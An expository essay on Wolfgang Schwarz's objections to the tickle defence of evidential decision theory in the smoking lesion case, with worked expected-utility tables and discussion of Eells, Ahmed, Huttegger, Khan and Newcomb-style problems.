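# Wolfgang Schwarz on the smoking lesion and the tickle defence of evidential decision theory

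## Why does the smoking lesion trouble evidential decision theory, and how does the tickle defence reply?

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose when she is unsure what will result. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by her credence in that outcome (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1), then adds up the products. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which credences to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses her credence in each outcome given that she performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses her credence in what the act would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

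The theories agree about most everyday choices. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, and the smoking lesion is a stock example. In this imaginary case, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT seems to imply that a person who believes this should still give up smoking. The tickle defence is the standard reply on EDT's behalf.

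Wolfgang Schwarz, a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh since 2017, has examined that reply as someone sympathetic to CDT. In a 2019 blog post, *Why would you do that?*, he called himself "generally happy" with the theory. His main text on the smoking lesion is *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 post in his series on *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the opening post, *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he shared Ahmed's distrust of metaphysics and granted that EDT is the conceptually simpler theory.

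### Two ways of weighing an act

In his lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz starts from a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she will have had more fun if she does not study. The reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. She can repair it by letting her credences vary with the act. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

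EDT turns this method into a general rule. If an act A leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ in the possible states of the world K₁, …, Kₙ, its evidential expected utility is

U(O₁) × Cr(K₁/A) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Kₙ/A).

Here U is utility, and Cr(K/A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that A is true. CDT has a formula of the same shape with a different kind of supposition in it:

U(O₁) × Cr(K₁//A) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Kₙ//A).

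The double stroke stands for a subjunctive supposition, about what would be the case if A were true. Schwarz illustrates the contrast with Nazi Germany's attempts to build a nuclear weapon. If we suppose that the Germans *did* have one in 1944, we keep what we know about the war and infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using it. If we suppose instead that they *had* got one, we conclude that he would probably have used it. In the student's case the two suppositions give the same probabilities, since studying is a sign of passing only because it helps cause passing. If an agent is sure that her act doesn't influence the state K, Cr(K//A) equals her credence in K.

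The best-known case in which EDT and CDT conflict is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the agent is 95% confident in the predictor, taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000, so under EDT the agent should take one. Under CDT the agent should take both, because the contents are already settled and taking the transparent box adds £1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. Schwarz thinks taking both is clearly right.

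Defenders of CDT say the two theories disagree because EDT ranks acts by their value as news, while CDT ranks them by what they would achieve. An act is bad news if learning that one will do it should make one expect a worse outcome than learning that one will not. Taking both boxes is bad news because it indicates that the million is missing, but it does not remove the million.

### The smoking lesion

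We cannot decide between the theories using Newcomb's problem alone, because intuitions about it are so divided. An objector to EDT would like a case with the same structure on which nearly everyone agrees, preferably without an uncanny predictor.

In the 1950s, as it became known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both the smoking and the cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take a hypothesis of this kind seriously. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT, discusses Fisher's hypothesis in a later chapter, *Decision*. If the hypothesis were true, he writes, smoking would be "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health". The hypothesis is false, but the smoking lesion thought experiment needs only an agent who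 believes it.

So imagine someone who knows that smoking and lung cancer go together and who is sure that smoking does not cause cancer. She puts the correlation down to a gene variant that causes both, by separate mechanisms. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and strongly prefers being free of cancer to having it. In his notes Schwarz gives her these utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
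|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Do not smoke | −10 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column. But because she regards smoking as a sign of the gene, her credence in cancer given that she smokes, Cr(C/S), is higher than her credence given that she does not. Schwarz sets these at 0.8 and 0.2. The evidential expected utility of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of not smoking is −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so under EDT she should not smoke. (The notes misprint the final 0.8 as 0.2, which doesn't affect the result because it is multiplied by zero.)

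EDT can advise against smoking even when the credences are less extreme. Write x for Cr(C/S) and y for Cr(C/not-S). Smoking has an expected utility of −9x + (1 − x), or 1 − 10x, and abstaining has one of −10y, so abstaining wins whenever x − y is greater than 0.1. That threshold is the pleasure of smoking divided by the badness of cancer, here 1/10, so it shrinks as cancer gets worse. If cancer were a hundred times as bad as smoking is pleasant, a gap of just over 0.01 would be enough. In Jeffrey's version of the case, the credences in cancer are 0.093 for those who continue and 0.025 for those who quit. The gap is modest, but on his utilities quitting still comes out ahead by 1.8. A defender of EDT therefore gains little by pointing out that a realistic correlation would be weak.

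Under CDT, the agent uses the same credence c that she will get cancer for both acts, because smoking has no influence on cancer. The expected utility is 1 − 10c for smoking and −10c for abstaining, so smoking is better by exactly 1 whatever c is. If she thinks cancer is as likely as not, for example, the figures are −4 and −5.

Almost everyone sides with CDT here, as Schwarz remarks in the 2021 post. Someone who believed that smoking *causes* cancer, and had the same credences of 0.8 and 0.2, would do the same evidential calculation and get the same totals. Abstaining makes sense for that person. But someone who believes the gene is responsible gets no protection by abstaining. She gives up something she enjoys and only suppresses evidence about a gene she already has or lacks.

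### How the tickle defence works

The tickle defence keeps EDT's formula but challenges the assumption about credences, namely that a person in this situation would think cancer more likely if she smokes than if she does not.

That depends on how she believes the gene leads people to smoke. The most plausible story is that it gives them a strong desire to smoke, which a person can normally feel before deciding anything. If she notices a craving for cigarettes, she can already infer that she probably has the gene, and if she notices none, that she probably doesn't. Once she has taken this into account, her choice whether to smoke gives her no further evidence about her genes.

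The technical name for this relation is screening off. In the definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a cause screens off one of its signs from one of its effects when knowledge of the cause makes the sign superfluous as evidence for the effect. In the tickle defence the desire D does the screening. Given D, smoking no longer changes the probability of cancer, so that

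Cr(C/S and D) = Cr(C/not-S and D),

and the same holds given that D is absent. The reason lies in the assumed causal route. Some people with the craving give in to it and others hold out, because of the price of cigarettes, say, or a promise to a spouse. If the gene affects smoking only by way of the craving, those who give in carry it no more often than those who hold out.

The reply works even if the agent feels the craving and remains quite unsure whether she has the gene. It requires her credence in cancer to be the same number c whether she supposes that she smokes or that she doesn't. The evidential calculation then gives the same values as the causal one, 1 − 10c for smoking and −10c for not smoking, so she should smoke under EDT too.

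Numbers help to show where the original calculation went astray. Suppose that nearly everyone with the desire smokes and nearly everyone without it abstains. Credence in cancer is then about 0.8 given the desire and about 0.2 given its absence, and the expected utilities are roughly these:

| What the agent has noticed | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| A desire to smoke | −7 | −8 |
| No such desire | −1 | −2 |

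The −7 and −2 in the first calculation come from different rows of the table. Smoking looked so bad because the calculation compared a smoker who has the desire with an abstainer who lacks it. No one who knows which row she is in has that choice. Smokers in the population still get cancer more often, but that statistic is no longer the right guide for someone who knows whether she has the desire, because it leaves the desire out.

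Jeffrey makes a related point in his treatment of Fisher's hypothesis, where the gene itself is the screening factor. In his model, quitting is preferable by 1.8 while the smoker is uncertain which variant she carries. If she became sure that she had the bad one, continuing would be preferable by 4.2, and if she became sure that she had the good one, by 4.96. So she prefers quitting only because she is uncertain. Jeffrey adds that neither of the latter cases applies to an actual smoker unless she somehow becomes sure of her gene. The tickle defence is attractive here because it replaces a gene that she cannot inspect with a desire that she supposedly can.

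The tickle defence is named after a noticeable inner sign. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice would give you no further evidence about the box, so even according to EDT you should take both boxes.

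The reply looks stronger than it is as a general defence of EDT because, in the smoking lesion, smoking is better than abstaining whether or not the agent is going to get cancer. This is also why the size of c doesn't matter. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a case without that feature. A man at the cinema wants popcorn and is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal moves him to. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. If he follows EDT, he becomes inclined to go, takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, and becomes even more inclined to go. By the end his act may well carry no further evidence, but he has persuaded himself to make a pointless trip. I think most readers would agree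 that Sobel's objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the smoking case.

### Eells and Jeffrey

The defence goes back to Ellery Eells, who developed it in 1981 and 1982, and to a 1981 article by Jeffrey. In the introduction to his 1982 book, *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells explains his unusual combination of views. He agreed with causal decision theorists that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought this was no reason to abandon the evidential rule. He aimed to show that the rule, properly applied, prescribes the same choices as CDT in all the alleged counterexamples.

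Eells wanted the same verdicts as CDT but kept EDT because it is more economical. EDT needs only credences and utilities, while a causal theory also needs some account of causal influence or of what would happen if one acted differently. If Eells was right, EDT could reach the causal verdicts without such an account. Even David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called the noncausal theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" before rejecting it over Newcomb problems.

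Eells's argument was more general than the story about a craving. In the passage that Huttegger quotes, he assumes that the common cause leads a rational person to the telltale act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best, and that she believes this about herself. So if she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about the common cause that her act could give her. Later writers call this kind of self-knowledge a metatickle. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober described the 1982 defence as assuming that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. There they tried to do without this assumption.

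Jeffrey emphasized that a person acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from the ones she began with. He revised his decision rule so that an option is choiceworthy only if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives on the hypothesis that one will finally choose it. Sobel reports that by 1983 Jeffrey had come to think that the revision does not solve all the problem cases.

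Schwarz questions the tickle defence in only one of his two discussions of it. In the lecture notes, he presents it as the response that friends of EDT give and refers students to chapter 4 of Ahmed's book. In his post on that chapter, he notes that Ahmed endorses the defence, but says it depends on two assumptions: that the gene works through a desire, and that the agent knows her own desires by introspection. He thinks both are open to question, and the second worries him more.

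## What does Schwarz think is wrong with the tickle defence?

Schwarz's main complaint is that he sees no good reason why a rational person must know her own desires. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* he also raises an objection to the defence's other assumption, that the gene works through a desire, but accepts Ahmed's answer to it.

### A gene that acts between intention and act

The objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In his variant of the case, the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. Knowing one's desires is then not enough to screen off smoking from cancer. Suppose that half of the people who share the agent's desires have the gene, whether or not they intend to smoke. Of those who intend to smoke, 90% of gene carriers do so, but only 30% of the others do. The gene is then present in 75% of those who smoke, but in only 12.5% of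 those who intend to smoke and don't. Smoking is therefore bad news even for someone who knows exactly what she wants and intends.

According to Sobel, a case of this kind led Jeffrey to reject his own revised rule, which evaluates each option on the hypothesis that one will finally choose it. In Jeffrey's example, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and anything that stopped one from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. Sobel found this hard to believe, because it takes something like a cerebral haemorrhage to stop someone from acting on a final decision, and that would seldom strike two prisoners together. The smoking version is easier to believe, because a gene could well affect self-control.

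Ahmed replies in a footnote that people in this position can choose only between *trying* to smoke and something like not smoking, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. With the figures above, the agent's credence that she has the gene is 0.5 whether she tries or not. If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the gene gets cancer and no one else does, then on the utilities used earlier, trying has an expected utility of −4.4 and not trying has −5. The difference of 0.6 is the probability that an attempt succeeds multiplied by the pleasure of smoking. So under EDT she should try, and Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about this.

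His agreement may seem surprising, because *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) denies that a person's options are tryings, intentions or decisions as we ordinarily describe them. It asks how to describe an act before calculating its expected utility. Schwarz gives some small credence to being paralysed, or to being a brain in a vat with no arms. If raising his arms were one of his options, it would look attractive simply because people who raise their arms are not paralysed, and that is no reason to raise them. Van Fraassen's variant has the same problem, because the description "smoking" includes the success of the intention, which the agent cannot guarantee by deciding.

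Schwarz thinks that treating decisions as the options is "on the right track", but that ordinary descriptions of decisions raise their own problems. He borrows an example from Jeffrey, in which a marksman has such fine control over his rifle that he in effect chooses among thousands of positions. "Deciding to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them. A list of exact joint angles would, but the marksman would not recognise it as what he had decided. People can also be unsure what they have decided. Schwarz therefore proposes "virtual" propositions, one for each decision the agent could make, which do not describe the decision or anything else.

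His two positions are compatible, because Ahmed's reply needs an option that gives no evidence about whether the intention will succeed, and a virtual option can meet that need as well as a trying can. Schwarz's account of choice also helps with a more extreme gene that makes people try to smoke regardless of what they believe and want. He contrasts reaching a junction on a hike, where the way you turn depends on your beliefs and desires, with falling out of a helicopter, where they make no difference. People with the extreme gene would be like the person falling. They would have no choice about smoking, so the question of what they should choose would not arise.

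### Must rational people know what they want?

Ahmed's case for self-knowledge, which draws on the philosopher Paul Horwich, is that someone without full information about her credences and utilities could not apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz calls this "just confused". A person who does not know her utilities may be unable to work out the expected utility of her options, but decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best relative to the beliefs and desires she actually has. She could do this every time without knowing anything about those beliefs and desires.

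The marksman shows how this is possible. When the wind picks up, he adjusts his aim in a way that fits his goals and information, though he could not state the credences behind the adjustment. Schwarz argues that real people do not consciously compute expected utilities whenever they choose, and that there is no reason to think ideally rational people would.

He also points out that Ahmed's own view of belief and desire doesn't support the requirement. Earlier in his book, Ahmed treats beliefs and desires as nothing more than a complicated pattern of preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can assign her credences and utilities that fit those preferences. The axioms don't imply that she knows what these credences and utilities are. Schwarz also doesn't think it's unrealistic for people to act on desires they don't know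 they have, since this happens according to many popular psychological theories.

Horwich's point is stronger if decision theory is meant to guide people as they deliberate. Huttegger thinks it is, and argues that a theory can guide a person only if she has access to the inputs it needs. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who finds it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she can't access introspectively. Stalnaker adds that this access needn't be conscious, because if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

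Huttegger's requirement limits who can use EDT as a guide, but it doesn't remove the objection to the theory. An agent who is ignorant of her desires still has credences and utilities, and together they settle which act has the highest evidential expected utility. If that act is the wrong one, EDT gives the wrong verdict about her, even if she could never have worked the verdict out. To rescue the tickle defence, one would also have to claim that EDT has no verdict on people who do not know themselves.

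David Lewis had objected to the defence on similar grounds in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). In the passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis concedes that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also address what is rational for a "partly rational agent". Such an agent may face a Newcomb problem because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she cannot quite tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts. Schwarz identifies the same two gaps. Sobel reports that Eells himself wanted a decision theory to apply to "less sophisticated agents".

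Huttegger replies to Lewis that ordinary people can't do everything CDT requires either, since they would have to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He argues that to find out which theory is better, we should compare them as applied by agents who can carry them out.

That is a reasonable answer to Lewis, who treats ignorance of one's desires as a failure of rationality. It is less effective against Schwarz, who holds that a perfectly rational agent can be ignorant of her desires. He therefore need not make the concession Lewis makes. On his view, testing EDT at its best does not require excluding such agents.

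### Can deliberation supply the missing knowledge?

According to Schwarz, Ahmed also suggests (pp. 104ff. of the book) that a person who starts out ignorant of her desire might learn about it by deliberating. If she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will smoke. She can infer from this that she probably has the desire, and the act itself then gives her no more evidence about the gene.

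Schwarz accepts that people learn about themselves in this way. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, his post on the previous chapter, he discusses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them dead unless you are one yourself, and you are confident that you aren't, but you also believe that only a psychopath would press the button. If you decide to press it, you can hardly remain confident that you are not a psychopath. Schwarz says that real agents notice which way they are leaning, and that ideally rational agents plausibly do too.

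He adds that this effect matters for CDT but that EDT can ignore it, because what one should do under EDT does not depend on what one believes one *will* do. He bases his objection to Ahmed's suggestion on this point, and it takes the form of a dilemma. If the agent is already certain that she will smoke, then smoking is no longer news to her, but she has made up her mind, and the expected utility of abstaining is undefined. To calculate it she would need her credence in cancer given that she abstains, Cr(C/not-S), which is usually defined as Cr(C and not-S) divided by Cr(not-S), and Cr(not-S) is zero. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, then smoking is still bad news, and under EDT she should abstain.

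We can check the second half of the dilemma by supposing that the agent becomes steadily more confident that she will smoke, while her two conditional credences stay fixed at 0.8 and 0.2. These values come from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes on the smoking case.

| Credence that she will smoke | Credence that she will get cancer | Rise in that credence if she learns that she smokes | Expected utility of smoking | Expected utility of abstaining |
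|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −7 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −7 | −2 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.006 | −7 | −2 |

EDT compares smoking with abstaining, and the gap of 5 against smoking has not shrunk by the last row. Ahmed's suggestion is tempting because, as the third column shows, learning that she smokes would by then barely change her expectations. But learning that she will abstain would still be very good news.

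### What the agent might learn besides her likely act

Schwarz doesn't mention Eells or metatickles in his post. His dilemma is a response to Ahmed's brief suggestion, and it assumes that deliberation changes only the agent's credence about what she will do. In Eells's argument, the agent also learns about her beliefs and desires, which can change the conditional credences that the table holds fixed.

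Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument for the smoking case. Let T be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let G be the proposition that she has the gene. If the gene can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires, then once T is given, the gene makes no difference to whether she smokes:

Cr(S/T and G) = Cr(S/T and not-G).

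If she knows T, she can drop it from both sides, so smoking is as likely with the gene as without it. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the gene is also equally likely whether or not she smokes, and smoking is therefore no evidence of cancer.

She need not know T at the outset. Sobel describes how Eells thought she could learn it. She works out the expected utilities and tentatively leans towards one act. She then treats that leaning as evidence, works out the expected utilities again, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that her acts would by then be independent of anything they do not cause.

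A small model shows how this could avoid Schwarz's dilemma. Suppose 95% of people with the desire smoke and 5% of people without it do. Whether or not they smoke, the probability of cancer is 0.8 for people with the desire and 0.2 for people without it. As the agent becomes more confident that she has the desire, her expected utilities change as follows.

| Credence that she has the desire | Cr(C/S) | Cr(C/not-S) | Expected utility of smoking | Expected utility of abstaining |
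|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −6.70 | −2.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −6.98 | −5.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −7.00 | −7.03 |

In the last row, smoking becomes slightly better than abstaining. But the agent is only about 94% confident that she will smoke, so she has not made up her mind and the value of abstaining is well defined. Schwarz's dilemma does not cover every case, because an undecided agent can reach the causal verdict using EDT if she learns enough about her desires.

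The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1982 that deliberation might not take her that far. Huttegger explains Skyrms's model for Newcomb's problem, and it carries over to the smoking case. Skyrms assumes that the agent becomes more confident of whichever act currently looks better. He also assumes, on Eells's behalf, that the gap between her two conditional credences closes as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts out evenly divided, the gap is wide and abstaining looks better, so she leans towards abstaining. The gap then narrows until it reaches 0.1 and the two acts tie. If she leaned any further, smoking would look better and she would lean back towards it. So she gets stuck at the tie, expecting to abstain but not certain of it. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding agent is nearly sure that she should take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian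 doubts". Only an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will take both boxes settles on taking both.

Huttegger instead assumes that the gap keeps closing throughout deliberation, whichever act the agent favours and even when the acts tie. He sees no reason why a sophisticated deliberator should stop examining her attitudes just because two acts look equally good. After a tie, the gap narrows further and the causally better act comes to look better than the other. He shows that in Newcomb's problem such deliberation leads the agent to take both boxes from almost any starting point.

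The model also deals with the undefined value in Schwarz's dilemma. When the agent's credence in an act reaches zero, Huttegger fills in the missing conditional credence by continuity, using its values when the act is very improbable. This removes the division by zero but does not help Ahmed's original suggestion. If the conditional credences stay at 0.8 and 0.2, continuity gives abstaining a value of −2, which is still higher than the value of smoking. Smoking can have the higher value only if the conditional credences have already converged.

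Khan finds that Huttegger's result holds for the smoking case but not for every problem on which the two theories disagree. She shows that in problems structured like the smoking case, the two acts tie when the conditional credences differ by a fixed amount, which is 0.1 for smoking. Any process that keeps bringing the credences together must eventually pass this point, so its exact course does not matter.

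Khan's counterexample is a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements reliably, has already decided where to wait. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. Under EDT, the acts tie when the traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and her credence that he is there given that she flees add up to 0.9. If the two credences move towards each other at the same rate, their sum never changes, so the traveller always ends up staying if it starts above 0.9 and fleeing if it starts below. A leading causal account instead recommends a mixed choice that gives fleeing a probability of 0.474. Deliberation under EDT would reach that figure only if the credences changed in a very particular way, and Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed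 to reconcile EDT with causal decision theory.

The difficulty with the smoking lesion is that the conditional credences may not converge. Huttegger's model assumes that they do, but he admits that this assumption can fail. Deliberation may cycle without settling, or a predictor may know more about how the agent decides than she can learn by introspection. Huttegger thinks that an agent who believes something like this about herself cannot see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means acting purely on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses.

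But a person with a hidden desire may have integrity in this sense. The desire is part of her utilities, and she may act on it by the rule she endorses. She does not know she has it, however, so the reconciliation also needs the introspective access that Huttegger assumes and Schwarz does not think rationality requires. In the small model above, she must be almost 99% sure that she has the desire before smoking becomes the better choice, and at 95% abstaining is still much better. Noticing a tentative leaning would hardly make anyone that sure, especially if the leaning came from an expected-utility calculation and not from a craving.

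## Is there a coherent case in which the theory still wrongly advises against smoking?

Ahmed has another argument, which doesn't require the agent to know what she wants. She only needs to know that smoking is bad news and that this would be her reason for abstaining. The argument is on pp. 96–99 of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), at the end of the section on the tickle defence. Schwarz reconstructs it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, though he isn't sure he entirely follows the reasoning. In response, he works out what a smoking case would have to look like for EDT to give bad advice, and then checks whether Ahmed's assumptions hold in it.

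### Ahmed's weaker argument

The argument is a reductio of the claim that there is such a case. Suppose that under EDT the agent should abstain, and that she knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she then decides to abstain, all she learns is that she did so because smoking is worse news. This may tell her that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it tells her nothing about whether she has the gene. So smoking is irrelevant to whether she has the gene, which contradicts the supposition that it is worse news.

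The final step, from abstaining to smoking, is sound because her present credence in the gene is a weighted average of her credence given that she smokes and her credence given that she abstains. If her credence given that she abstains equals her present credence, her credence given that she smokes must equal it too.

The weak point is the claim that she learns nothing about whether she has the gene by abstaining for this reason. This is true if people with and without the gene would have the same reason to abstain. If the gene made smoking only slightly more pleasant, and everyone still dreaded cancer far more than they enjoyed cigarettes, followers of EDT who had the gene would abstain as reliably as those who lacked it, and smoking would not be a sign of the gene. But a gene could also change people's desires so much that smoking was bad news for those without it and good news for those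 with it. Someone who abstained because smoking was bad news for her would then have evidence that she lacked the gene.

### How Schwarz builds the case

Schwarz assumes that the agent can't tell by introspection whether she has a strong desire to smoke. For smoking to be a sign of the gene, she must also believe that people with the gene are more likely to smoke, and there has to be some explanation of why they are.

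Schwarz assumes that carriers tend to smoke because smoking is rational for them, given what they want. If the desire instead made them smoke without involving their reason, the gene might as well cause smoking directly, which Schwarz thinks would weaken the case. Likewise, lacking the gene should make it rationally permissible for non-carriers to abstain, rather than making them abstain by reflex.

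These conditions are easy to meet by the standards of CDT. A gene that turned a slight dislike of smoking into a slight liking would be enough. But a defender of EDT could object that people with a slight liking for smoking would still be irrational to smoke if they took smoking as a sign of cancer. Schwarz therefore wants a case that is compatible with EDT being the correct theory and with the agent believing she is rational.

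In Smoking Lesion 2, the agent believes that a gene causes cancer and, by a separate route, an overwhelming desire to smoke. Carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay healthy. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent is a non-carrier but doesn't know it. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking and strongly prefers not getting cancer. Schwarz says that this is still the original smoking lesion with some details added.

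To see why the desire has to be so strong, suppose that smoking has a utility of 20 for carriers and 1 for everyone else, and that cancer has a utility of −10 for everyone. For a carrier, smoking has a total utility of 10 with cancer and 20 without it, while abstaining has −10 with cancer and 0 without it. The worst result of smoking is better than the best result of abstaining, so carriers who follow EDT will smoke however likely they think cancer is. If smoking had a utility of only 5 for them, they would abstain whenever they thought smoking raised the probability of cancer by more than 0.5.

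### What the two theories recommend

Schwarz gives no figures for the case, so the ones here are illustrative. The agent has credence 0.3 that she has the gene. She believes that all carriers and a tenth of non-carriers smoke, and that the probability of cancer is 0.9 with the gene and 0.1 without it.

Her credence that she will smoke is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If she smokes, the probability that she has the gene is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81, and the probability of cancer is about 0.75. If she abstains, she can't have the gene, and the probability of cancer is 0.1. CDT uses her unconditional credence in cancer, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Her own utilities are the same as the smoker's in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The table compares her with a carrier who has the same credences.

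| | EDT: smoke | EDT: abstain | CDT: smoke | CDT: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, a non-carrier | −6.5 | −1 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| A carrier | 12.5 | −1 | 16.6 | −3.4 |

Under EDT she should abstain, by a margin of about 5.5, while under CDT she should smoke, by a margin of 1. Since she doesn't have the gene, her actual chance of cancer is 0.1 whether or not she smokes, so abstaining only deprives her of a small pleasure.

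The example would still work if no non-carriers smoked, instead of a tenth of them. Smoking would then be conclusive evidence of the gene, and its expected utility under EDT would fall to −8. Everyone could then follow EDT. Carriers would smoke because of their overwhelming desire, and non-carriers would abstain because smoking is a sign of the gene. Schwarz was looking for this kind of case, where the correlation doesn't depend on anyone being irrational by EDT's standards.

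### Why Ahmed's argument doesn't apply

Ahmed's argument assumes that the agent *knows* smoking is bad news. In Smoking Lesion 2, smoking is bad news for non-carriers and good news for carriers, as the EDT columns show. The agent doesn't know whether she is a carrier, so she doesn't know whether smoking is bad news for her. Smoking can be bad news for her, and EDT can therefore recommend abstaining, without her knowing that it is bad news.

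If she did know that smoking was bad news for her, Ahmed's conclusion would follow. She could infer that she was not a carrier, and smoking would then give her no further evidence about cancer. So the reductio does show that no one in this case can know that smoking is bad news for her while it remains bad news.

Ahmed's argument also fails if we restate it in terms of *cancer*. One might reply that the agent does know that smoking is evidence of cancer, since that holds for carriers and non-carriers alike. Suppose she also knows that she would abstain only because smoking is a sign of cancer. Abstaining would still be informative, because it would show that the prospect of cancer outweighed her desire to smoke, which is never true of carriers.

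### Could she work out that she lacks the gene?

Schwarz is "not fully convinced" that Smoking Lesion 2 is coherent, though it looks all right to him. He doesn't say what might be wrong with it. We could test its coherence by asking what the agent could learn from her own evaluation of the two acts, though Schwarz doesn't try this in the post.

Suppose she notices that abstaining comes out better for her. She knows that smoking would come out better for any carrier, so she can conclude that she has no overwhelming desire and no gene. The probability of cancer is then 0.1 whether or not she smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of 0 and abstaining −1, so under EDT she should now smoke. Finding that smoking now comes out better doesn't make her suspect that she has the gene, provided she remembers her earlier result, because a carrier would never have found abstaining better.

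The case therefore works only if she doesn't know how the acts compare given her own beliefs and desires. That seems coherent, since Schwarz finds it easy to imagine someone who always chooses the best act while knowing nothing about her own beliefs and desires. But he also thinks that rational agents notice which act they are inclined to choose, and a reliable inclination to abstain would give her the same information as the calculation.

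Noticing a less reliable inclination to abstain might not be enough to make EDT recommend smoking. Suppose she notices that she is inclined to abstain, but thinks that carriers sometimes have this inclination too before they go on to smoke. If all carriers with the inclination and a tenth of non-carriers with it would still smoke, EDT favours abstaining until her credence that she has the gene falls below about 1.4%. For the inclination to lower her credence that far from 30%, it would have to be more than thirty times as likely in a non-carrier as in a carrier. So in Smoking Lesion 2, EDT can still advise against smoking after she has observed some of her own inclinations, but not if she has an accurate view of her preferences.

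A further difficulty arises if she knows that she has decided to abstain and that carriers never decide this. She can then be sure that she lacks the gene, so she has reason to smoke if she can still change her mind. Jeffrey's revised rule would have ruled out abstaining, because abstaining looks worse than smoking on the hypothesis that she will finally abstain. Smoking passes Jeffrey's test if the act adds no evidence once the decision is known, since smoking then beats abstaining by 1. But before she decides, the original rule still recommends abstaining.

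Someone could also have an *overwhelming* desire to smoke without noticing it, odd as that may seem. The case needs a desire strong enough that carriers smoke whatever the risk, and desires that strong are usually the hardest to miss. But what matters here is the strength of a preference, which need not be felt as a craving. Someone who has never smoked may not know what she would give up for cigarettes. It is harder to imagine that she could ask herself whether she would accept cancer in order to smoke and have no idea of the answer. Such an agent would be psychologically strange, but the description of her is not contradictory.

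### Robots that don't know what they like

Schwarz asks whether the literature already contains a case like his. The researcher Abram Demski had described at least a closely related case by August 2017, four years before Schwarz's post, in a forum post called *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Demski thinks the original smoking lesion is ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others, but if they followed EDT they wouldn't be inclined to smoke. Much the same problem led Schwarz to add the overwhelming desire.

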